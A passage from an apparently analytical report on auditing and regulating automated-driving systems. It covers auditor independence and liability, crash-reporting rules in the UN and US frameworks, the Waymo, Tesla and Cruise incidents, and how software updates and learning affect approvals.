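The first gap is easier to close. The Commission's rules contain a general sentence that lets the authority test any performance requirement, even if no specific test exists for it. A similar sentence in R185 would allow assessors to check every requirement, but not oblige them to. To close the second gap, the drafters would have to decide case by case whether to add a requirement or delete the check. Removing the assessment provisions, one of the UK's options, would end the inconsistencies, but each authority would then have to invent its own method.

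### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A manufacturer seeking EU approval can apply to the authority of any member state and normally pays for the assessment. An authority or technical service known for being strict may therefore lose business.

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their own auditors. These auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the regulator, which randomly assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid them from a central fund and had other teams repeat some of the measurements. These changes made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and the factories reduced their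 pollution.

The remedy would transfer fairly easily, although measuring smoke is much simpler than judging a safety case and vehicle inspectors in Europe may well be less corruptible than the auditors in the study. An authority could collect the fees, assign the technical service at random and have a second team repeat one check in ten. But random assignment would achieve little where only one or two technical services can do the work.

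#### Internal and external reviewers

The draft GTR requires an independent review of the safety case but does not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance asked for permission to use internal reviewers with enough organisational separation, as ISO 26262 allows. It argued that external review of every safety case would create problems over proprietary information and the supply of reviewers, and might not improve quality.

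An internal reviewer knows the system and can talk to the engineers every day, so she may find more errors than an external auditor would. But she depends on the company for her salary and promotion, so internal review works best as a first check, followed by an authority that reads her original comments as well as her conclusion. If she objected to a claim about operation at dusk and withdrew the objection a week before launch, the authority should ask why.

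#### Competence

The Commission's rules require assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and to understand the link with cybersecurity. They don't list any qualification in machine learning, so an assessor could meet the listed requirements without knowing how to check whether a training set contains test images.

R185 has its own rule on the competence of authorities. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland asked whether the rule also applied to authorities that receive an approval from abroad, and the United Kingdom explained that it applied only to those that grant one. This makes sense, because mutual recognition would save little work if every country had to be able to repeat the assessment. But a country that accepts the approval relies on the competence of an authority that the manufacturer chose.

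#### Liability for a wrong approval

The Alliance also asked who bears responsibility if a reviewer approves a safety case and a safety problem then emerges. The EU rules settle part of this question. Approval means that the authorities accept the remaining risk when the vehicle enters service, but the manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

National law largely determines whether the auditor is also liable. In the implant case, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. In 2021 French appeal courts found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The threat of liability gives auditors a reason to be more thorough, but it could also drive them out of a market that already has few. Limiting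 liability to problems a competent auditor should have found, and requiring insurance for it, seems a reasonable compromise.

### The US carmakers' objections

The Alliance supports the idea of a safety case but argues that rules about processes do not set a minimum level of safety. A company can follow every procedure and still build a dangerous car, and an audit's result depends on who carries it out.

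This is correct for a management system on its own, as the implant case shows. But the UN texts also require a safety case, which the Alliance itself says should be the real proof of safety, and they set requirements for how the vehicle drives. Auditing the processes helps show whether the records behind the safety case are reliable. American self-certification sets no minimum standard for driving behaviour either.

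The objection about capacity is stronger. The Alliance wrote in February 2026 that no jurisdiction had the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft proposes. It added that the draft includes no timetable for the review, no procedure for disagreements and no route of appeal, and that NHTSA has no legal authority to approve vehicles before sale.

Some evidence suggests the Alliance is right about the shortage. In August 2026, four years after the Commission adopted the EU's automated-driving rules, the Dutch authority RDW (2026) published its guideline on how technical services can apply to assess vehicles under those rules. But authorities have some experience. The German authority approved a Mercedes lane-keeping system under UN Regulation No. 157 in December 2021, although the system drove only on motorways and at no more than 60 km/h.

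Sampling reduces the work. If a safety case has 2,000 claims and each takes half a day to check, one person needs 1,000 working days, or about four and a half years, to check them all. Checking only the 100 claims with the worst consequences if wrong takes ten weeks, but choosing them requires as much expertise as checking them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters' parent body opened a series of workshops in October 2026, co-chaired by Canada, France and Japan, where authorities and manufacturers can compare interpretations and practice. The guidance on the two UN texts should also help. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes a table that sets the legal text beside explanations and examples.

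To protect trade secrets, the Alliance asked for confidentiality agreements, redacted public versions and disclosure limited to what the assessment needs. The EU rules allow sensitive files to be inspected at the manufacturer's site, which meets much of this concern. But the Alliance goes too far in asking that assessors not let information from a competitor's assessment influence them. An assessor who has seen one shuttle fail to detect a lowered level-crossing barrier should ask the next manufacturer about barriers, and can do so without revealing whose shuttle it was.

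Confidentiality is harder to manage when a supplier, rather than the vehicle builder, owns the driving software. The UK and its approval agency have discussed approving the driving system separately, in a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. An assessor could then audit the supplier directly, without repeating the work for every vehicle that uses the system. The paper warns that requirements may be hard to divide, that companies may withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. For example, a vehicle builder might mount the camera 20 cm lower than the supplier assumed, and neither company's audit would necessarily cover how that affects the system at dusk.

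### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has its own procedure, called *conformity assessment*, in which the provider of a high-risk AI system must show before selling it that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. For most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider carries out the assessment itself. An outside organisation, called a *notified body*, is involved mainly in biometrics, and there only in some cases. Where AI is a safety component of a product such as a medical device, the existing assessment of the product also covers the Act's requirements.

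Under the original timetable, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

Neither date matters much for the shuttle's driving software, because the Act lists road vehicles separately, along with aircraft and marine equipment, and almost none of its duties apply directly to products on that list. The Commission must take the Act into account when it writes new rules for vehicles, but it does not have to adopt the assessment procedure.

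The vehicle rules could borrow the powers that procedure gives a notified body, where one is involved. The body can see the training and test data as far as its task requires, and can run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. It can also demand access to the trained model and its parameters, but only if all other reasonable methods have proved insufficient. This reserves the most sensitive access for cases that need it. With the same powers, the shuttle's auditor could check the dusk encounters against the training set without having to argue for her right to see it.

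### Proposals for independent audit of AI

Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, propose a more general auditing system for AI in areas such as transport, healthcare and finance. It would combine risk assessments before use, an audit trail from recorders like those in aircraft, and checks that the AI follows local rules. Government agencies could require the audits, courts could treat them as part of reasonable care, and insurers could refuse cover without them.

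Insurers are particularly interested in the audit trail because they need to know who caused an accident. In one of the paper's examples, a garage repairs a flat tyre on a self-driving car and throws off the sensors, leading to a crash. The researchers suggest a "chain of custody" in which everyone who works on the car has accreditation and insurance.

One proposal is for auditors to apply rules with only two possible results, compliant or non-compliant. This works for checking whether the manufacturer kept its video for ten years. It works less well for judging whether 60 encounters at dusk are enough evidence for a claim, because the answer depends on the claim, the other evidence and the consequences of a miss. A rule could set a minimum number, but manufacturers would then tend to collect exactly that many.

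Falco and colleagues model AI auditing on financial auditing, which they regard as trustworthy apart from cases of fraud such as Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and $27 million from other services to it, so it had a lot to lose by being strict. Falco and colleagues recognise this conflict of interest. They suggest licensing AI auditors and punishing misconduct with fines or loss of the licence.

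Financial auditors can also ask a company's bank how much money the company has, but the shuttle's auditor has no such independent source. She could create one by putting her own camera beside the route. If it recorded ten pedestrian encounters at dusk each evening, a month without a miss would show that the miss rate was probably below 1%. That would not be enough to confirm the manufacturer's claim of one in 1,000, but it would be five times as much evidence as the company's own 60 encounters.

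## What monitoring and incidents have shown

*In-service monitoring* means collecting and reporting safety data once a product is in use. A shuttle in service produces evidence every day, whereas an auditor's own roadside camera gives a month of it. Monitoring can reveal problems that were impractical to look for before release, provided the rules cover the right events and the maker reports them fully.

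### Which events a maker must report

Under GTR 26 and R185, as Sandhu and colleagues summarise them, manufacturers must report critical events promptly, send follow-up reports within 30 days where required, and submit safety-performance data every year. Reportable events include collisions, operation outside the ODD, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications. These duties do not yet bind anyone, because R185 is not in force and no country has written GTR 26 into its law.

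Companies in the United States already have to report some crashes under an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which has applied since June 2025, covers crashes on public roads in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was active at any time in the last 30 seconds before impact. Because of the 30-second window, a company cannot leave out a crash on the grounds that the system handed control back just before it. A vehicle can count as "involved" without touching anything, for example if a robotaxi brakes sharply and two cars behind it collide.

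A company must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, if an airbag deploys, or if any vehicle in the crash hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Less serious crashes of automated vehicles go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated vehicle hit the other one. Companies can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or untruthful reports, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

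The biggest difference between the two systems concerns events in which nobody gets hurt.

| Event | GTR 26 and R185 | US order |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle hits a pedestrian | Reportable | Reportable within five days |
| It leaves its ODD but hits nothing | Reportable | Not reportable |
| It makes an emergency manoeuvre and hits nothing | Reportable | Not reportable |
| It breaks a traffic rule but hits nothing | Reportable as a failure to meet a driving requirement | Not reportable |

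The last row follows from the draft GTR, which requires the system to comply with traffic rules, and the UN list of reportable events, which includes failures to meet the driving requirements. A proposal on GlobalAutoRegs notes that collisions are reportable in any case, under a separate criterion for critical occurrences.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published in May, explains why the agency is keeping the order unchanged. Some commenters wanted companies to report near misses and miles driven. NHTSA replied that this would add to the burden, and that the order was designed to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. If one company reports 50 crashes in 50 million miles and another reports ten in one million, the first appears five times as often in the public data, although its crash rate is a tenth of the second's. NHTSA can ask for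 mileage when it investigates, but outsiders have to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

Outsiders may also be unable to learn whether a vehicle was inside its ODD when it crashed. The reporting form includes this question, but companies may claim the answer is confidential business information. Such confidentiality seems hard to justify for a driverless service, because the public needs the answer to tell whether a crash is evidence about the system's driving or about its domain monitoring.

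#### Disagreement over thresholds

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that the draft GTR's reporting thresholds would cover trivial events. "Medical attention" could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy, and a car may need towing because a light bump broke a sensor. The Alliance asked for the thresholds in the US order instead. The first complaint is fair, and the US test of transport to hospital is clearer. But the US order has the same tow-away rule for automated vehicles, so adopting it would not fix the second problem.

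The European Commission has proposed thresholds based on a more precise measure, *delta-V*, which is the change in a vehicle's speed during a collision. They appear in its October 2026 list of candidate amendments, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs. A shuttle that goes from 30 to 10 km/h on impact has a delta-V of 20 km/h, whether or not its sensors are damaged. Delta-V works less well for collisions with pedestrians, because a three-tonne shuttle barely slows down when it hits one.

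Performance problems without a collision are harder to define. Another proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would interpret these as deviations or limitations that affect the system's driving inside its declared ODD and either pose an unreasonable risk or go beyond "expected variability". If the manufacturer predicted that its shuttle would miss one pedestrian in 1,000 at dusk, an observed rate of one in 1,000 is within expectations. An authority would need to know what the manufacturer had predicted before release. The safety case is the natural place to record that prediction.

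### Counting harm and counting near misses

*Lagging* indicators count harm, such as deaths, injuries and collisions, while *leading* indicators count events that tend to precede harm, such as near misses, hard braking and following too closely. Leading indicators provide data faster, but they are useful only if someone shows that they are related to harm.

*Safety Monitoring Framework* (2022), written by the transport research company TRL for the UK Department for Transport, recommended using both. Under its proposed British scheme, a maker would report injury collisions immediately and most other data periodically. It would also immediately report any event showing that the safety case was no longer valid, even if nobody was hurt. Suppose the shuttle's logs showed five missed pedestrians in 1,000 dusk encounters. If the claim of fewer than one miss in 1,000 were true, five or more misses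 would occur less than 0.4% of the time, so the authority should be told about them before the shuttle hits someone.

#### The Commission's test

The Commission's October 2026 test measured how well distance headway (the distance to the vehicle in front) and time to collision distinguish crashes from normal driving in records of human driving. Distance headway scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832 on the *area under the curve*, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

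The number of false alarms an indicator would raise depends on where engineers set the threshold, so it cannot be read from the score alone. Suppose each indicator's values follow bell curves of equal width for crashes and for normal driving. A headway threshold low enough to catch 80% of crashes would then also flag about 20% of normal driving. A time-to-collision threshold that caught the same share of crashes would flag about 30%. If one stretch of driving in 10,000 ends in a crash, the headway indicator would flag about 2,500 normal stretches for each crash it caught.

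That makes it a poor alarm for a single vehicle, but it could help monitor a fleet. Suppose the indicator flagged 20% of 10,000 stretches one week and 23% of 10,000 the next. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about one percentage point, so something has probably changed, perhaps the software, the traffic or a sensor. Engineers would have a reason to investigate long before there were enough crashes to reveal a change.

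How long before the crash the indicator is measured also matters. In a rear-end collision, the distance to the car in front falls to zero, so a reading taken at the last moment detects the crash instead of predicting it. Neither indicator is much use for predicting a collision with a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. A fleet needs several indicators, chosen to match the hazards in its own safety case.

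### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo has the largest published record of driverless operation. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody behind the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin through January 2025. It uses crash data from Waymo's reports under the NHTSA order and mileage data from the company.

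| Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected serious injury or death, all crashes | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Any reported injury, vehicles colliding at junctions | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment, vehicles colliding at junctions | 91% | 76% to 98% |

Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer. The researchers divided the crashes into eleven types and found no type in which Waymo was significantly worse.

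The human baseline came from police crash records and official traffic estimates for the same areas. The researchers limited it to similar vehicles and roads, excluding motorways, and adjusted it for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human injury rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. This correction favours Waymo, but it is reasonable because Waymo has to report even alleged injuries. It also makes little difference here, since a 96% reduction would still be about 94% without it.

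The study counts every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever caused it. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of vehicles waiting at a light, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Counting such crashes avoids arguments about fault, and the study does the same for the human baseline.

The study is open to criticism because Waymo employees carried it out. The crash reports are public, but the mileage is the company's own figure. Insurance data offer a partial check, because injured people have good reason to claim whether or not the police came. Researchers at Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with a baseline of human drivers' claims, and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Waymo supplied the mileage for that study too.

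A second limitation is that the baseline is the average driver, not the competent and careful driver in the UN rules. In the earlier example of drunk and sober drivers, the average crash rate was twice the careful driver's. If the same ratio held for serious crashes in these cities, an 85% reduction against the average driver would be a 70% reduction against the careful one. At the lower end of the interval, a 39% reduction against the average, Waymo's crash rate would be 22% higher than the careful driver's. TRL suggested another comparison, with professional drivers in licensed fleets, because such services would replace them.

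The study also provides little evidence about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, a death rate four times the national one would still be plausible by the 3/*n* rule. There is nevertheless strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash and injure people less often than average drivers on these streets, but it doesn't apply to other makers' systems.

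### Tesla and a domain that nobody enforced

Tesla's Autopilot is driver assistance, so neither GTR 26 nor R185 covers it, but it shows what can happen when a maker specifies an operating domain and lets the product operate outside it. The owner's manual described the steering function as intended for limited-access highways, which have no crossing traffic, but the software let drivers use it on many other roads.

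In May 2016 a Tesla driver using Autopilot died in Williston, Florida, when his car went under a lorry crossing the highway. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents but cannot make rules, recommended in 2017 that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. In March 2019 another Tesla driver died in almost the same way in Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB named Tesla's failure to limit where the system could be used as a contributing factor. It also criticised NHTSA for having no method of checking that carmakers had such safeguards.

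Tesla told investigators that operating-domain limits did not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where to use it. This position is consistent with the legal definition of driver assistance, but it relies on drivers knowing the limits and respecting them. An NHTSA investigation that closed in April 2024 found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part.

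An auditor could have found this problem before either death, with the manual and a test drive. She would have tried to switch the system on along a road with crossing traffic and found that she could. She could also have asked what share of Autopilot miles were driven on such roads, since the cars had satellite positioning. But no US rule obliged Tesla to enforce the limits in its own manual, so she had no requirement to audit against and her finding would have been only advice.

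Monitoring after release was weak too. According to NHTSA, Tesla received data mainly on crashes in which an airbag or seat-belt tensioner fired, which make up about 18% of the crashes that police record. Tesla therefore could not be certain how many crashes involved Autopilot. In December 2023 the company recalled more than two million cars to add warnings and controls through a software update. Four months later, after further crashes, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part.

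### Cruise, an unforeseen situation and an incomplete account

A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, raising separate questions about the car and the company.

The car pulled over because its software had classified the collision as a side impact. Leaving the traffic lane is sensible after a minor side impact but very dangerous when a person is under the car. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November and estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 to 100 million miles.

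Cruise's cars had driven about five million miles without a driver at the time. Even at the higher rate, there was a 61% chance of covering that distance without such a crash, so test driving was unlikely to reveal the problem. A review of the stopping manoeuvre could have revealed it. A reviewer would ask where an injured person might be at the start of each action the car can perform after a collision. One of the first places to consider is under the car, because vehicles do run people over. Cruise had not foreseen this situation, but a careful company could have done so and tested it on a track with a dummy.

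#### What regulators were told

Cruise met several regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said the company had shown it video only up to the first stop and had not mentioned the dragging, which the department learned about from another agency. Cruise disputed this and said it had played the full video. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information.

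Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. According to the firm's report, which Cruise published in January 2024, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings. Staff had planned to rely on the video to show the dragging, but connection problems interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody described it aloud. The firm found poor judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

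Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA under the crash-reporting order also left out the dragging, an omission that is harder to excuse because a bad connection cannot explain it. In September 2024, the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty over the reports. In November, it admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. Losing its permits probably harmed the company more than these penalties. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and its owner, General Motors, ended funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

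An audit is less likely to predict that a company will withhold facts about a crash than that its cars will fail to brake properly. An auditor could have compared Cruise's earlier crash reports with the raw video to see whether they left out anything embarrassing. She could also have asked who approved each report and whether an engineer who had watched the video had to sign it. But if the earlier reports were complete, she would have found nothing wrong, even though the company might still omit facts after a worse crash, when the pressure to do so is greatest.

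A better safeguard is to rely less on the company's description. A rule could require the company to submit, for every reported injury, the full recording from before the impact until someone moves the vehicle. In 2026, commenters asked NHTSA for some form of independent verification, but the agency declined because it would delay the first report. NHTSA checks other sources, such as police reports and complaints, and investigates further when it sees fit. Requiring a recording need not delay the first report, since the company could send the recording a few days later.

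### Waymo and stopped school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop sign is extended, with some exceptions for divided roads. In September 2025 a bystander filmed a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta driving round such a bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. By 20 November the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year.

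The need to stop for school buses was foreseeable. The rule is in every state's driving handbook, and Waymo had designed its cars to follow it, but they did not do so reliably.

None of these cases was reportable under the US order, because no car hit anything. They also didn't affect Waymo's crash statistics, which can be excellent while a particular dangerous behaviour continues. NHTSA learned of the problem from the video, and the count in Austin came from cameras the district had fitted to its buses. The UN rules would have required Waymo to report these traffic violations, but only if it had noticed them. As NHTSA argues, a duty to report all near misses would be a burden. A duty to report only a short list of serious violations, such as passing a stopped school bus or running a red light, would be much less of a burden and would have covered these cases.

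Human drivers in the United States also pass stopped school buses illegally, an estimated tens of millions of times a year according to a national survey of bus drivers. Waymo's illegal passes still fall short of the standard of a competent and careful driver, who would stop, though they might be excusable if the standard were the average driver.

An auditor could have tested this with a real bus in a car park. She would have had Waymo's cars approach from ahead, from behind and from a side road, with the bus's lights on and off and its stop sign partly hidden. In Atlanta the car came out of a driveway beside the bus, an angle that a simple test might omit. She would have needed many runs, because a car that fails once in 50 encounters has a 67% chance of passing 20 runs without a mistake. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 150 runs. Most of these would have to be in simulation, with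 enough runs in the car park to check the simulator.

Mistakes by remote assistants were another possible cause, besides the driving software. According to the NTSB's preliminary report on one Austin case from January 2026, a remote assistant was asked whether the bus had its signals on and wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. An audit limited to the car would miss this kind of mistake. The auditor could show the assistants 200 recorded scenes, some with active signals and some without, and count the wrong answers.

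Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and filed a recall covering about 3,000 vehicles in December. The Austin district's cameras recorded more violations after the update, and its total had passed 20 by January. Because the district had its own cameras, it could tell that the repair was incomplete without waiting for Waymo to report it.

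## Systems that change after approval

An audit or test result describes a product as it was on a particular date. By the time anyone relies on that result, the software, the street or the people nearby may have changed. Waymo, for example, updated its cars in November 2025 to deal with school buses, so its crash record up to then came from an earlier version of the system.

### Five kinds of change

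The imaginary town shuttle could change in any of these ways after an authority approved it.

| Change | Example | Is the audited system still in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning inside the product | Each shuttle adjusts its own neural network after a day's driving | No, and every shuttle becomes a different system |
| Update from the maker | Engineers retrain the network and send it to all the shuttles | No, but the maker knows what replaced it and when |
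| Stored memory or settings | A shuttle remembers where its scanner tends to give false alarms | Only if the audit covered what is now in the memory |
| Changed environment | A hedge grows at a bend | Yes, but the evidence may no longer fit the road |
| People adapting | Pedestrians learn that the shuttle always stops | Yes, but the evidence may no longer fit their behaviour |

Learning inside the product is the hardest kind of change to audit. If the 50 shuttles in a fleet learn separately, they will have 50 different networks within a day, and an auditor who tests one will find out little about the other 49. The auditor could examine the learning procedure, but the networks it most recently produced would still be untested.

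An update gives engineers a single new version to test before release. An auditor can use a checksum, a short code computed from the software's files, to confirm which version a shuttle is running. The checksum changes if even one number in the network changes, so an auditor can tell from it that the software is different, but not whether the difference matters.

Memory can change a system's behaviour without that check detecting it. Suppose the shuttle has recorded a hedge as a source of false alarms and now needs stronger evidence before it brakes there. It will be less cautious when a child steps out from the hedge, although its program and network are exactly those the auditor examined. Simple settings are less of a problem. If a car's owner can choose a following gap of 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds, an auditor can test all three. If a memory can hold too many values to test, the law should probably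 treat it as learning. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group behind GTR 26 and R185 has put "software parameter adaptation" on its list for the second phase, and that heading could cover such cases.

The environment can change while the software stays the same. At its 30 km/h limit on the wet 8% hill, the shuttle needs about 15 m to stop and can see 24 m. If the hedge grows until the clear view is 14 m, the shuttle can no longer stop in time. A town might repaint a parking strip as a cycle lane, so the same kind of place now calls for different driving. Engineers call this *concept drift*, and a UN paper on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists it among the risks of operation.

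People's behaviour also changes after approval. The earlier collision estimate for the shuttle was based on someone stepping out at close range in one of every 10,000 pedestrian encounters. If pedestrians discover that the shuttle always yields and start stepping out three times as often, collisions will triple unless it gets better at avoiding them. Drivers adapt too, and one who has had no takeover request in a year may take longer to respond to the next.

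### Why a better version needs new evidence

Suppose engineers run version 1 of the shuttle's software through 1,000 scenarios, and it fails 10. They retrain the network and run version 2 through the same scenarios, and it fails 5.

| | Version 2 passes | Version 2 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 passed | 986 | 4 |
| Version 1 failed | 9 | 1 |

The failure rate has halved, from 1% to 0.5%, but four of the five failures are new. They occur in scenarios that version 1 passed and that its safety case correctly recorded as passes. Someone who had only the old results would have checked the ten scenarios that version 1 failed and found only one of the five failures.

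The old safety case may also depend on precautions outside the software. Because the manufacturer knew about the ten old failures, it might have rerouted the shuttle around one junction and told the dispatcher to hold it during markets. These precautions do not address the four new failures. The average also does not measure severity. The ten old failures could all be needless stops and the four new ones all collisions with pedestrians.

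If the 1,000 scenarios are a fair sample of the shuttle's domain, version 2 fails in about 0.4% of the situations that version 1 handled, though the true share could plausibly be between 0.1% and 1%. Most of those situations are not among the 1,000, so nobody knows which they are.

Even the improvement may not hold for scenarios outside the list. The result changed in 13 scenarios, improving in nine and worsening in four. Two versions that were equally good overall would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time.

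Road mileage goes out of date even faster. Suppose a company runs 2,000 robotaxis, each driving 200 miles a day, and replaces the software every six weeks. Each version then drives about 17 million miles. If there are no deaths in that distance, the company can use the 3/*n* rule to rule out only a death rate more than about 15 times the US average. To rule out lower rates, it has to add up miles from several versions and argue that the versions behave alike in the ways that matter.

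### Regression testing

Engineers look for new failures by *regression testing*, which means repeating old tests after a change and comparing the results case by case. The table above is the output of a regression test.

In a conventional driving system, separate modules detect objects, predict their movements, plan a path and control the brakes. If engineers change only the planner, they can keep the evidence about detection and retest only the planner and whatever uses its output. They need to show that the modules exchange the same kinds of data as before and that nothing else depends on the planner. This can go wrong, but it takes much less work than retesting the whole system.

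An end-to-end model has no such boundaries, because a single network turns sensor data into driving decisions. Retraining it to handle school buses can alter any of its internal values, and it may then drive differently at a roundabout. In the worst case it loses an ability it had, which engineers call *catastrophic forgetting*. UNECE's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records Canada's request to add regression and catastrophic forgetting to the list of risks in a draft UN reference document. The safe assumption is that any update could affect any behaviour, so engineers have to repeat all the tests.

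Repeating them all still leaves several gaps.

Results can vary between runs of the same software, for example because small timing differences change what the network receives. Suppose version 1 has 20 borderline scenarios and fails each of them half the time. Two runs of version 1 would each produce about ten failures, and about five of the failures in the second run would be scenarios it passed in the first. The four new failures of version 2 could therefore be noise. Engineers can check by running each scenario many times on both versions, which is feasible in a simulator but very slow on a track.

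An end-to-end model is also harder to test in simulation. Engineers can test a planner that receives a list of objects by inventing lists, but an end-to-end model needs realistic camera images, including glare, dirt and reflections. Engineers can train the model to output the objects it detects along with its steering, which makes failures easier to investigate, but the model may not have based its steering on those objects.

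A test list also loses value with use. If engineers add similar scenes to the training data after each failure, the model may improve on the list much more than on the road. An authority could keep 200 scenarios secret and run them on each version. With a 0.4% rate of new failures, 200 scenarios would have a 55% chance of revealing at least one, so a secret list helps but is not enough on its own.

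Finally, a system can become less safe and still pass its tests. If version 1 stopped 2 m short of a pedestrian and version 2 stops 20 cm short, both pass. Comparing the distances would show the deterioration before it became a failure.

#### Proposals for end-to-end systems

Japan's October 2026 paper, which raised the concerns about reproducibility and root causes mentioned at the start, also describes advantages of end-to-end systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they can respond flexibly to traffic, and they cost less to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps. Japan proposed that the drafters identify the issues, then discuss them along with possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and only then consider amendments. The proposal contains no test or limit yet. Under the mandate for the second phase, also on GlobalAutoRegs, at least two rounds of amendments are expected,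 with intermediate drafts by January 2028. Until the rules are amended, authorities must assess end-to-end systems under rules written for any kind of ADS.

Driver assistance has reached this problem sooner because its rules are more prescriptive. In *ADAS L2 developments*, a presentation from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) explain that end-to-end systems may not meet all of UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance. Holding such a system to specific limits is sometimes impractical, and traditional tests assume that it behaves more repeatably than it does. For example, a programmer can write a maximum sideways acceleration into a conventional controller, but a network that learned steering from examples has no line of code where that limit could go, although engineers can add a separate limiter after the network.

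Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval regulation allows exemptions for technology that is incompatible with an existing rule. The manufacturer has to explain the incompatibility, describe measures that make the technology at least as safe, and support this with test results. The approval at first covers only one member state. Gouweleeuw and Mostert say that monitoring should then address the specific exemptions, and that the authority and the manufacturer should assess how each software update affects them. This seems right, because a test result that justified an exemption for one version may not justify it for the next.

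### Learning in the vehicle under GTR 26

GTR 26 and R185 exclude the hardest kind of change, which is ADS software learning online, in the vehicle, in a way that changes driving behaviour in real time. Sandhu and colleagues write that the framework assumes this will not happen, but in their heading they call it a prohibition. An authority can refuse approval to a car because it learns this way only if the texts prohibit such learning. Otherwise, the authority has to find another requirement that the car fails, such as the duty to support its safety case with valid evidence.

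In December 2025, the European car-parts suppliers' association CLEPA and the international carmakers' association OICA proposed a clarification of the draft. The title listed by GlobalAutoRegs describes the proposal as a clarification of the "statement on use of artificial intelligence", and the word "statement" fits an assumption better than a ban.

The phrase "in real time" is also ambiguous. Suppose a shuttle records its journeys by day and retrains its network on board overnight. Its behaviour never changes during a journey, but by morning it is running a network that nobody has tested. For safety purposes this is the same as learning on the road, and it would help to state this in the guidance on the two texts.

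The industry has not pressed for software that learns in the vehicle. In the discussion of FIA's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper from the international federation of motoring organisations, OICA's expert agreed with the FIA about online learning and supported requiring approval for new versions of AI software relevant to type approval. When OICA presented CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), the ITU's expert praised the practice it described, in which developers test, freeze and then deploy the software.

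### Updates under UN Regulation No. 156

A frozen system still receives updates. UN Regulation No. 156 (R156), in force since January 2021, covers them in the countries that apply it. It requires the manufacturer to have a *software update management system*, which an authority audits and certifies for up to three years. For the shuttle, an update would go roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer records the new software version, with data such as a checksum that can confirm its identity, and the vehicles that will receive it.
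2. It assesses whether the update affects any approved system, or changes any of the parameters on which an approval depends.
3. If the update does affect an approval, the manufacturer asks the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one, and the software's identification number changes.
4. If it does not, the manufacturer documents the reasons and can release the update without asking.
5. The vehicle must be able to return to the previous version, or enter a safe state, if an update over the air fails or stops halfway.

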